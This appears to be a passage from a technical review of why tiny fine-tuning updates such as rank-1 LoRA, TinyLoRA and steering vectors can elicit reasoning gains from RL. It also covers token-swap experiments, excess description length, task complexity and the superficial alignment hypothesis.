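This conflicts with Thinking Machines' finding that even rank-1 LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning in RL. However, Thinking Machines says this requires getting a few key details right, and Tian and colleagues used a default learning rate for all their small-update methods, which may not have suited LoRA. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an adapter that runs alongside each feed-forward block scored 68.6, slightly more than full fine-tuning, so training few parameters was not in itself the obstacle. The Qwen models' pass@8 scores with LoRA and full fine-tuning are also much closer, so after LoRA training they could solve nearly as many of the problems, but less reliably.

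### When a few parameters are enough

Model size matters most clearly when a model learns from another model's reasoning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For the version with 32 billion weights, 29 solutions were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. Their loss on held-out solutions still fell, so they were evidently getting better at predicting R1's text but not at solving problems.

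A bigger model also has more weights to adjust, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers repeated the training on the largest model with rank-1 LoRA, which trains only 0.03% as many parameters. Performance still improved substantially, even though the roughly 10 million trained parameters amounted to less than 1% of the number of weights in the smallest model.

Small models can reason well after a small update if they start from the right checkpoint. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) cites Tina, a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues trained using LoRA and RL. Tina reached over 43% on the 2024 AIME, or about 13 of the 30 problems. But it started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on many of R1's solutions, so the LoRA training did not have to teach it to reason from scratch.

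Khan and colleagues' experiments seem to count against small updates. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion weights for at most 24 hours each on a single graphics card, at a cost of about $7. They tried LoRA at ranks 8, 64 and 256 and concluded that rank 8 was too low for RL to improve reasoning. At rank 256, two models earned steadily more reward during training, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got sharply worse on MATH-500.

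Rank 8 should have been enough for that last model, since Sinii and colleagues raised its MATH score from 28.7 to 65.3 by training about 43,000 parameters, many times fewer than a rank-8 adapter has. A likelier explanation is the short training, which could be fewer than 300 steps. Khan and colleagues could not fit full fine-tuning into the GPU's memory, so they could not check whether it would have done better under the same limits.

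The best result was for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been through extensive RL. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9 to 40.0. At the start of training its answers averaged about 3,150 tokens, close to the limit of 3,584, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish in time. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B each have nine competition scores, all within 0.1 points of their values before training. Randomly sampled answers from a changed model would normally vary more than that, so the evaluation may have run without the trained adapter. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models could not improve.

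The number of parameters a model needs to train depends on the training signal, even for the same task. Qwen2.5-7B improved a great deal with 100,352 trained parameters when it learned from its own answers, while the instruction-trained version gained little or nothing from R1's answers. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LoRA adapters of many sizes on models with 1 and 4 billion weights and found that a model needs fewer trained parameters when the reasoning in its training examples is more effective. The amount of data also matters, and *Bits That Count* reports that limits on how much information an adapter can absorb predict when LoRA will perform worse than full fine-tuning.

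Most of the successes with very few trained parameters are in mathematics, on problems with one short answer that a program can check. The models' pretraining data already contained a great deal of mathematics. By contrast, 100 trained parameters could not store a list of 1,000 new names and telephone numbers, because at two bytes each they take up only 200 bytes.

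## What a small update changes inside the model

A model uses the same weights for every token it reads or writes, so even a tiny update acts thousands of times in a long answer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two routes along which information travels. The residual stream carries a change up through the later layers, and attention carries it forward to later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention units in each of 80 layers, times 100 tokens). A change also spreads through the text, because every token the model picks becomes part of its next input.

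### From a rank-1 update to a steering vector

With a rank-1 LoRA update made of a column a and a row b, a weight matrix W turns incoming activations x into

W'x = Wx + a(b·x)

If c is the average over many tokens of b·x, the number that measures how strongly x lines up with b, the added part splits into two terms:

a(b·x) = ca + (b·x − c)a

The term ca is the same for every token, so it is a steering vector. The other term is the error from treating the whole update as a steering vector. If b·x is 9, 10 and 11 on three tokens, the fixed vector 10a is off by at most 11%. If b·x is −5, 0 and 5, the average c is zero, so the steering vector has no effect, while the actual update pushes two of the three tokens in opposite directions.

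The match is closest for matrices that write directly to the residual stream. In other matrices, such as those that compute attention queries, the fixed vector enters partway through a layer, and the rest of the layer transforms it differently for different inputs.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive steering vectors from LoRA updates in general. They multiply an update by a strength s, calculate how fast a layer's activations change as s rises from zero, and average that rate over a set of inputs. The result is approximate partly because the rate differs between inputs and partly because activations don't change linearly with s. The bound on the second error grows with the square of s, so halving s cuts that bound to a quarter. The approximation therefore suits updates that change activations only a little, and an update with few trained parameters may still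 change them a lot.

For some tasks, b·x seems to be nearly constant. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to choose either risky or safe options in invented scenarios, then tested whether it would describe itself that way. They recorded what the adapter added at 40 tokens, half of them from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 adapter can use 64 directions, but nearly all the additions lay along one line.

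That makes the adapter equivalent to a rank-1 update, though the size of the additions could still vary. Fixed vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters, which is better evidence for a constant addition. The vector also worked in two other tasks, where the model had to identify a function or a city behind a codename, but the researchers added it only at the codename.

A fixed vector can produce conditional behavior. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding the same vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, made the model choose correctly on nearly every new example. This apparently worked because the vector changed what attention picked up from the prompt, so its effect depended on whether the prompt contained the trigger.

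Reasoning adapters fit the approximation less well. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on all 448 matrices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With the adapter, the model solved 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 7, compared with 18 after full fine-tuning. The value of b·x varied widely from token to token. In one matrix it was largest on "Wait", and in another on single-letter variables and exponents. Steering with these directions had a visible effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and by then the model kept backtracking.

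Even so, Sinii and colleagues recovered most of the gain from RL by training fixed vectors in every layer, although they suspect that adding the same vector at every token limits performance. For image and video generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over steering vectors. Random vectors of the same length made the images worse, which shows that the direction was critical.

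### How a few tokens redirect an answer

A model turns its final activations into a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. This raises a token's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%. The same increase can therefore change which token is most likely when the top scores are close, but has little effect when one token is far ahead.

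In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in one layer at a time. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where no later layer can process it, the vector closed more than half of the gap to full training. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the untrained model's prompt raised its average score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a weaker version of this effect with "Step".

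Vectors in earlier layers worked differently. The shift they caused started out identical for every token and still pointed in almost the same direction one layer later. As it passed through more layers, its direction varied more from token to token, so it came to depend partly on the input.

RL with full fine-tuning also leaves most token choices unchanged. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) had base models answer MATH-500 problems greedily and checked, token by token, whether the RL-trained version had a different top choice. In four pairs of models, the top choice differed at 1 to 4% of positions. The RL model's choice was usually the base model's second or third, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. The base model's uncertainty (the entropy of its next-token probabilities) was about 8 to 13 times as high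 where the two models differed as elsewhere.

Replacing the base model's token with the RL model's at every disagreement gave exactly the RL model's score, which is almost guaranteed because greedy decoding then reproduces the RL model's own answer. A more informative test used the RL model's tokens only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold, which affected 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens. The resulting score matched the RL model's in one model pair, came close in another and clearly beat the base model's in the other two. Random substitutions at the points of disagreement didn't help.

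In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two RL-trained versions of it. The base model scored about 8% on the 2024 AIME, and the RL models scored about 25% and 45%. Inserting an average of 38 tokens from the weaker RL model into each of the base model's answers raised its score to 25%, and inserting 280 from the stronger one raised it to 44%. Inserting 29 base-model tokens into each of the weaker RL model's answers, or 173 into each of the stronger one's, lowered their scores to about 8%.

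The differences between the RL models and the base model clustered at the start of answers, with a smaller rise at the end, where a model formats its result and stops. The base model's uncertainty doesn't explain all of them, since the stronger RL model also changed some of the base model's confident predictions. SFT changed predictions at far more positions, throughout the answer.

### Which decisions change

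Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated the opening word from the later choices. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write answers to 120 AIME problems by random sampling, but inserted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL:

| Intervention on the base model | Pass@1 |
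|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Force "Wait" at set points | 4.5 |
| Force "Alright" as the first word | 13.2 |
| Force "Alright", then use the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Use the RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 |
| RL model, for comparison | 19.3 |

The token "Alright" alone accounts for 35% of the gain, and the later tokens add another 5.2 points. Making the base model output its own most likely token at the same positions adds only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit comes from which tokens the RL model picks.

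Zhang and colleagues examined the replacements in 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that altered the text, about 75% were ordinary changes of wording, 2.2% were numbers, and 2.1% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". Some of the pauses led into further reasoning, such as a check for double-counting after a total.

The base model's top token was different at each replacement, but random sampling can still pick a lower-ranked token. The correct answers averaged 239 replacements. If each had a 30% chance of being sampled, the chance of getting all 239 would be about 1 in 10¹²⁵, so in practice the base model would never write that exact text.

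A model doesn't have to produce one particular text to solve a problem, because many other texts reach the same answer. The base model solved 31% of the problems within 16 attempts and 62% within 256, about the same as the RL model's 61%. With the RL model's tokens inserted, it solved 67.5% within 256 attempts, but that gain is within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues add that no finite number of samples can establish what a model is unable to produce.

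### Compressing an update and training a small one

An update can be small because training could change only a few numbers, or because someone compressed a large update afterwards. Compression shows that a small solution exists, but not that training restricted to a few numbers would find it.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compressed the updates from full fine-tuning. They subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's, split the difference in each matrix into rank-1 pieces by singular value decomposition, and kept only the strongest piece for each matrix. They then scaled it up to the size of the whole update. For the RL algorithm DAPO, the strongest piece had 19% of the update's size, so they multiplied it by about five.

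Models rebuilt from these pieces reached an average of 99% of the RL-trained models' scores. Like the 90% mark in the work on intrinsic dimension, this is a share of the final score, so a model that went from 60 to 80 in training would keep 75% with no update at all. The contrast with other training methods is more telling. These are the rebuilt models' MATH-500 scores as a share of the fully trained models' scores:

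| Training method | Strongest piece only | Strongest 90% of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 56% | 89% |
| SFT | 2.5% | 47% |
| Distillation on another model's answers | 1.5% | 23% |

The enlargement probably explains part of the collapse after SFT. The SFT update was far larger than the RL update, with an average size of 10.75 against 0.01. Its strongest piece had only 8% of the SFT update's size, so enlarging that piece pushes the model about 13 times as far in one direction as training did. But keeping 90% of the pieces requires much less enlargement and still loses half the score, so the discarded pieces evidently mattered too.

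SFT can still work with a low-rank update. Ward and colleagues used it to train a rank-1 adapter that achieved 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three tests. Training restricted to one direction per matrix found a good solution that compressing an unrestricted update would probably have missed. Similarly, in the image and video generators, low-rank copies of the RL updates recovered less than steering vectors trained for the purpose.

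Training can also fail to find a good small update when one exists. Kulkarni and colleagues' trial-and-error search found better values for two TinyLoRA parameters than GRPO did.

Akgül and colleagues investigated both questions. To see whether a small adapter could hold what RL had changed, they trained a rank-32 adapter to reproduce the RL model's next-token probabilities on answers to just 100 problems. The adapter had 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model, and it matched the RL model on MATH-500 and GSM8K in all four pairs. However, that is still about 20 million parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the adapter learned from a model that RL had already trained.

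They then trained adapters without that guide. For each model, they chose 50 problems that it solved only some of the time and sampled 20 answers to each. At the high-entropy tokens, training made choices from correct answers more likely and choices from wrong answers less likely. This cost $5 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6 to 70.6, compared with the 65.6 they measured for Zeng and colleagues' RL-trained version.

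The comparison with RL is shaky, however, because Zeng and colleagues reported 78.2 for their model. For Mistral-7B, Akgül and colleagues measured 7.6% on GSM8K after RL, while Zeng and colleagues reported 75.0%. Akgül and colleagues' test conditions evidently lowered some models' scores, so the RL-free method may only have matched RL models that were scoring well below their best. The method did improve the base models under the same conditions, which shows that training can find a useful adapter of this size without RL.

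To see how the strongest piece affects the text, Cai and colleagues also took the opening of each answer from a model with only the rank-1 update and had the base model write the rest. Given the first 20 tokens, about a sentence, the base model came close to the fully trained model. In the example they give, the rank-1 model opens with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me", which contains no mathematics.

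### Style, format and length

An opening like that suggests that training may change only the style, format or length of answers. If so, giving the base model's answers the same style, format and length should produce the whole gain. Longer answers should do better regardless of content, and the trained model's advantage should vanish when all answers are the same length.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest support in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They started every answer by Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the same two tokens: a period with two line breaks, then "Okay". This raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78% without any change to the weights. The RL-trained version scored 75%. In their own RL runs, training raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the trained model differed most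 from the base model at the first two tokens.

On Zhang and colleagues' AIME problems, an opening word achieved only 35% of the gain. The difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain this, because in another study a fixed opening brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its RL version on the 2024 AIME. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model and stopped answers at 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the other study's limit, and either difference could have contributed.

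Better formatting explains little of the AIME gain from 10.0 to 19.3. About 12% of the base model's answers contained no final result. If those had been right as often as the rest, its score would have risen only to about 11.4. Formatting mattered more early in RL training, when 41% of attempts had no valid final answer, a share that fell to 3% by the end.

Length alone does not seem to explain the higher scores. The RL model's AIME answers were twice as long as the base model's, and opening with "Okay" lengthened Olmo's answers from 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average. But some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those with "Okay", and these scored worse than answers with no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same point, those that began with "Okay" still did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

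Copying the RL model's verbal habits hurt the base model's performance. The RL model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word at set points cut the base model's score by more than half. Inserting "Wait" and also opening with "Alright" reduced the score to 0.26%.

The effect of an opening word on a model's answers comes from what followed that word in training. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training stage. The model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", almost the same as the 38.3% for "Okay". With the original data, starting with "Chicken" gave a score of 2.4%, and the model made up a question about chicken nuggets instead of solving one factorization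 problem.

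## Measuring the information in an update

Opening Olmo's answers with "Okay" raised its MATH-500 score about as much as RL did, without training any parameters. The change has size zero when measured by parameter count, but someone still had to choose the two tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so the pair takes about 33 bits. Using bits, we can compare prompts, training examples and adapters on one scale.

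### Why a parameter count misleads

TinyLoRA's 13 trained numbers take up 208 bits at 16-bit precision and 416 bits at 32-bit. These are upper limits, and the numbers may hold much less information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter took up 8 bits.

Full fine-tuning leaves a wider gap between the number of weights changed and the information in the update. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, fine-tuned SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics problems that compress to about 30 million bits. Training may change every weight, but anyone who has the original model, the training code and those 30 million bits can repeat the run and get the same weights. The update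 therefore contains at most about a hundredth of a bit per weight, plus the information in the code.

The seed that regenerates TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices adds only about 32 bits to the total. It carries information about the task only if someone chooses it based on its results. Choosing the best of a million seeds could add up to 20 bits of task information.

Training settings can also count toward the information in an update. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of update and kept the best. Someone who sends the training data instead of the 13 trained numbers must also send the learning rate, which adds at most 2.8 bits for a choice among seven options.

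Equal parameter counts don't guarantee equal learning either. Thinking Machines compared two LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one with 250 million trained parameters in the attention matrices and one with 240 million in the feed-forward matrices. The attention adapter did worse, although it was slightly larger.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure information by how much training improves a model's predictions. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, the shortest code that would let someone with the same model recover that answer is −log₂ p bits long. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and 0 bits for 100%. This length is also the usual SFT loss with logarithms in base 2.

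Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of training. Alice wants to give Bob her fine-tuned model without sending billions of weights. She encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. Alice then encodes the second answer with the updated model, which usually takes fewer bits. They repeat this for each answer, and after training on the last one, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice.

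Part of her message goes on details that even the trained model can't predict, such as which of two equally good wordings an answer uses. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts this part:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the trained model's average cost on new examples from the same source. With four answers and a final cost of 0.2 bits, the sum might look like this:

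| Answer | Probability before training on it | Cost in bits | Excess over 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second | 76% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 87% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 87% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Alice sends 1.8 bits. Four new answers would cost the trained model 0.8 bits, so the EDL is 1.0 bit.

Bob can train on the same answers again without another message from Alice. If the extra passes lower the final loss to 0.1, the EDL rises to 1.4 bits. If they make the model overfit and raise the final loss to 0.5, the EDL falls to −0.2 bits, because the model now predicts new answers worse than it did on average during the first pass.

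EDL also depends on the learning rate. With a lower rate, the four answers might take 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 bits to encode during the first pass, and further passes might bring this down to 0.2 bits each. The trained model would be just as good, but the EDL would be 1.8 bits. Slow training can even raise EDL above the number of bits the trained parameters can store. If training adjusts a single 16-bit parameter so slowly that each of 100 examples takes 0.8 bits more to encode than it would with the trained model, the EDL is 80 bits.

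EDL is therefore a property of a whole training run, and readers should be careful about treating it as a measure of what the weights contain. Donoway and colleagues consider its dependence on the training procedure legitimate, since some procedures do extract information more efficiently than others, but they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks.

### Random labels, decisive examples and answer formats

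Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what EDL counts. In one, the labels are random coin flips. Encoding a hundred of them takes 100 bits, and new ones still take 1 bit each after training, so the EDL is zero. The model may well have memorized the hundred labels, in which case its weights hold about 100 bits that EDL leaves out. Memorizing a list of telephone numbers would also add nothing to the EDL unless the same numbers appeared in the test.

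In another toy setting, a model treats eight rules as equally likely, and each rule gives a different answer to a certain question. The right answer has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits. Seeing this single example rules out the seven wrong rules, and the model makes no mistakes afterwards, so the EDL is 3 bits however complicated the correct rule is. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all defensible replies. One worked example may be enough to show which kind of reply the task requires, and the model can already produce that kind.

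A yes-or-no label can also single out one of the eight rules. If only one rule predicts "yes", then a "yes" carries 3 bits, while a "no" carries only 0.19 because the model already gave it a probability of 7/8. The average is 0.54 bits. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit on average, but an unlikely label can carry several.

EDL includes what a model learns about the answer format. Suppose the required wording takes 20 bits to encode in the first example, 8 in the second, 2 in the third and none after that, while the number in the answer takes 7 bits every time because the model can't do the calculation. After four examples the EDL is 30 bits, all from the wording. Scoring only the number would give an EDL of zero. Another way to exclude the format is to teach it beforehand, for instance with a few examples in the prompt.

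A task made up of many separate pieces of knowledge behaves differently from one that needs a single decisive example. Say there are 100 facts, each question draws on one of them at random, and knowing the fact saves 1 bit. For K facts and n training examples, Donoway and colleagues derive an expected EDL of about

K × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

This table compares the 100 facts with the choice among eight rules:

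| Training examples | EDL, 100 facts | Per example | EDL, eight rules | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.003 |

After ten examples, the model knows nearly ten facts, but only about one in ten new questions would use any of them, so most of what it has learned doesn't count toward the EDL yet. The EDL per example rises until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per fact, then falls because later examples mostly repeat what it knows. For the eight rules, the EDL per example falls from the start.

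The same weighting can make a change that affects few inputs look small. A rule that saves 1 bit on one question in a hundred saves only 0.01 bits on average, so EDL can be low even when the model handles rare requests very differently.

### Elicitation and teaching in trained models

The two columns of the table are simplified versions of teaching and elicitation. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether real models show the same contrast on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance.

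Summarizing companion experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories-1B, Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token falls steadily with more data in elicitation but rises at first in teaching. The most convincing evidence is that teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed and changed the rising pattern to a falling one. The target task was the same, so the difference came from what the model already knew.

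With 1,000 examples, EDL per example is falling in both columns of the table, so on a new task a falling curve points to elicitation only if the measurements start with very little data. A real task can also require a model both to choose among skills it has and to learn some it lacks, and the two patterns then overlap. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the logistic curve that relates trained parameters to recovered performance might offer a second way to tell them apart.

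In the same companion experiments, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning once the adapter had to absorb more than about 1 bit per trained parameter in teaching, or only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters would therefore start to fall behind at about 3 million bits in teaching and 30,000 to 300,000 bits in elicitation.

The limit for teaching is close to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found, so those adapters may have been full. The limit for elicitation is far lower, which suggests something other than storage space limited those adapters. Donoway and colleagues do not settle the cause. At the same rates, TinyLoRA's 13 numbers would reach their limit after about 1 bit at most. That fits TinyLoRA's weak results with SFT but doesn't explain its strong results with RL, because Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out EDL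 only for supervised training.

### Task complexity and the superficial alignment hypothesis

One can avoid the dependence on a training procedure by asking for the shortest program that does the job. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of that program. If the program may use a language model, only the additional instructions count:

C(T at score δ, given θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the weights θ and scores at least δ on task T

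To solve school mathematics problems, a program written from scratch would have to include a way to interpret English, but one that can call a language model may need little more than a prompt.

The definition is meant to settle a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in a 2023 paper, in which they turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Other supporters have cited how few parameters fine-tuning needs to change, or prompts that make base models follow instructions without further training.

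Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all of these as ways of writing a short program. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples and the code to train on them (much like Alice's message to Bob), or the weights of an adapter. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, but the length of any program that reaches it is an upper bound.

Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

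Most of the 4,358 bits are ordinary Python. The script for prompting takes up 3,704 bits and the script for training on examples takes up 2,832, which leaves about 650 to 1,500 bits for the examples. The script for an adapter is longer, at 8,376 bits, or 40 times the size of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. The total also depends on the programming language and on which libraries are left out of the count. These choices hardly matter for long programs, but at this length a difference of a few thousand bits may come from them rather than from mathematics.

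The 4,358 bits also don't measure how much information it takes to teach a model arithmetic, since part of the gain probably came from the form of the answers. Improving further, to 78.4%, took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and Lambert in 2025 cited this slow improvement as evidence against the hypothesis. They argued that if a model already had the knowledge, a few examples should bring it to its best score, and on many tasks they don't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task's complexity should be defined for a particular score, so the same task can be simple at 72% and complex at 90%.

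The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The hypothesis is now that a pretrained model can reach a relatively high score on many complex tasks with a relatively short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how high the score or how short the program must be, so they plot the whole trade-off between length and score. A critic and a supporter could accept the same curve and still disagree about whether it supports the hypothesis.

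A further criticism came from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted knowledge as superficial if training only the model's output layer could bring it out. By that standard, GSM8K requires more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this kind of training on Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Much shorter prompts did better, so the failure of output-layer training is weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

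### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on different versions of the same models to see which stage of training makes a good score easy to reach. With random weights, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits, or roughly 600 kilobytes. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score.

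Pretraining thus made a good score achievable, and later training shortened the program needed to reach it by a factor of about 500. The information in the longer programs was still needed, but later training used billions of tokens to put the equivalent into the weights, so the finished model does by default what the pretrained model did only with a long program.

It is hard to say how much of this was elicitation, because the post-training data for both models included material from the GSM8K training set or questions based on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. A model already trained on such problems needs only a small update to do well on GSM8K, whether the earlier training brought out an existing skill or taught a new one.

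The comparison also covers more than post-training, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the first stage of training as pretraining. The developers then put the models through mid-training, a further round on more selective data, before post-training. Olmo3-7B's mid-training used 150 billion tokens, over three times as many as its post-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes mid-training as a way to bring a model close enough to the desired behavior that RL needs to supply only a few bits. If that is right, some of the 500-fold reduction happened before post-training began.

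The program lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably far too high. SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the length needed to write out all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. But the training set compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program more than 1,000 times shorter, which contained the data and repeated the training, should produce the same weights.

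### Why RL may need less capacity than SFT

TinyLoRA's 13 numbers gained more than twice as much from RL as from SFT, and Morris and colleagues explain this by the amount of information each method asks a model to absorb. Thinking Machines had made a similar argument a few months earlier. In policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, the change that an answer causes is a product:

update = (gradient of the answer's log probability) × (reward − group average)

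The model wrote the answer itself, so new information about which answers are right comes only from the second factor. If an answer can only be right or wrong, its reward supplies at most 1 bit on average, no matter how long the answer is. SFT supplies information with every token. For answers of several thousand tokens, Thinking Machines estimate that RL takes in about 1,000 times less information per token than SFT.

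In one Thinking Machines experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter, with its 3 million parameters, has ample room for that, which would explain why it matched full fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL, learned from 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could reproduce its results.

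The limit of 1 bit per answer applies to this family of methods rather than to RL in general. A method that rewards individual tokens could supply many bits per answer, as the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out.

For TinyLoRA on GSM8K, the same calculation gives

7,500 problems × 3 passes × 4 answers = 90,000 answers

and so at most 90,000 bits. The real figure is lower, because a reward carries a full bit only when right and wrong are equally likely. At Morris and colleagues' starting accuracy of 76%, a reward carries at most 0.80 bits on average, and at 91% it carries at most 0.44.

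Even half of 90,000 bits is far more than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 parameters. The argument explains why 3 million parameters are plenty for RL, but not why 13 would be enough. Thirteen can be enough only if nearly all the rewards are redundant. This could happen if the task only requires choosing among a few ways of answering that the model already has, because the first rewards would determine most of the choice and thousands of later ones would confirm it.

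The advantage over SFT is also smaller for a whole training run than per token. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on an expanded version of GSM8K with 395,000 examples, which compress to an average of 76 bits each. At that average, 7,500 examples contain about 570,000 bits, roughly six times the limit for RL. The original examples would probably take more bits each, since the expanded set contains many variations on the same problems. RL partly offsets its low rate by scoring new answers on every pass, whereas SFT repeats the same ones.

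A model doesn't have to absorb all 570,000 bits to do well on new problems. Thinking Machines note that such totals measure the information needed to memorize the data. The more relevant quantity is the information that carries over to new examples without helping to solve them, such as a solution writer's habits of phrasing. SFT trains the adapter on those habits too, and a very small adapter has no spare capacity for them.

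### Whose answers the model learns from

Morris and colleagues' comparison of RL and SFT changed both the training method and the source of the answers. The model learned from its own answers in the RL runs, but from solutions it hadn't written in the SFT runs. They acknowledge that SFT on the model's own output might behave differently, so the source of the answers could matter more than the training method.

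The mathematics partly supports this objection. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the group average is not subtracted, wrong answers have no effect, and a policy-gradient step is the same as an SFT step on the correct answers the model has just written. SFT on such answers also supplies about as little information as RL. *sft v rl* calculates that if a model succeeds with probability α, a correct answer carries log₂(1/α) bits. At a 1% success rate that is 6.6 bits, but the model needs about 100 attempts to get one correct answer, so the average is 0.07 bits per attempt. If RL suits tiny adapters only because it supplies few bits, this kind of SFT should suit them as well.

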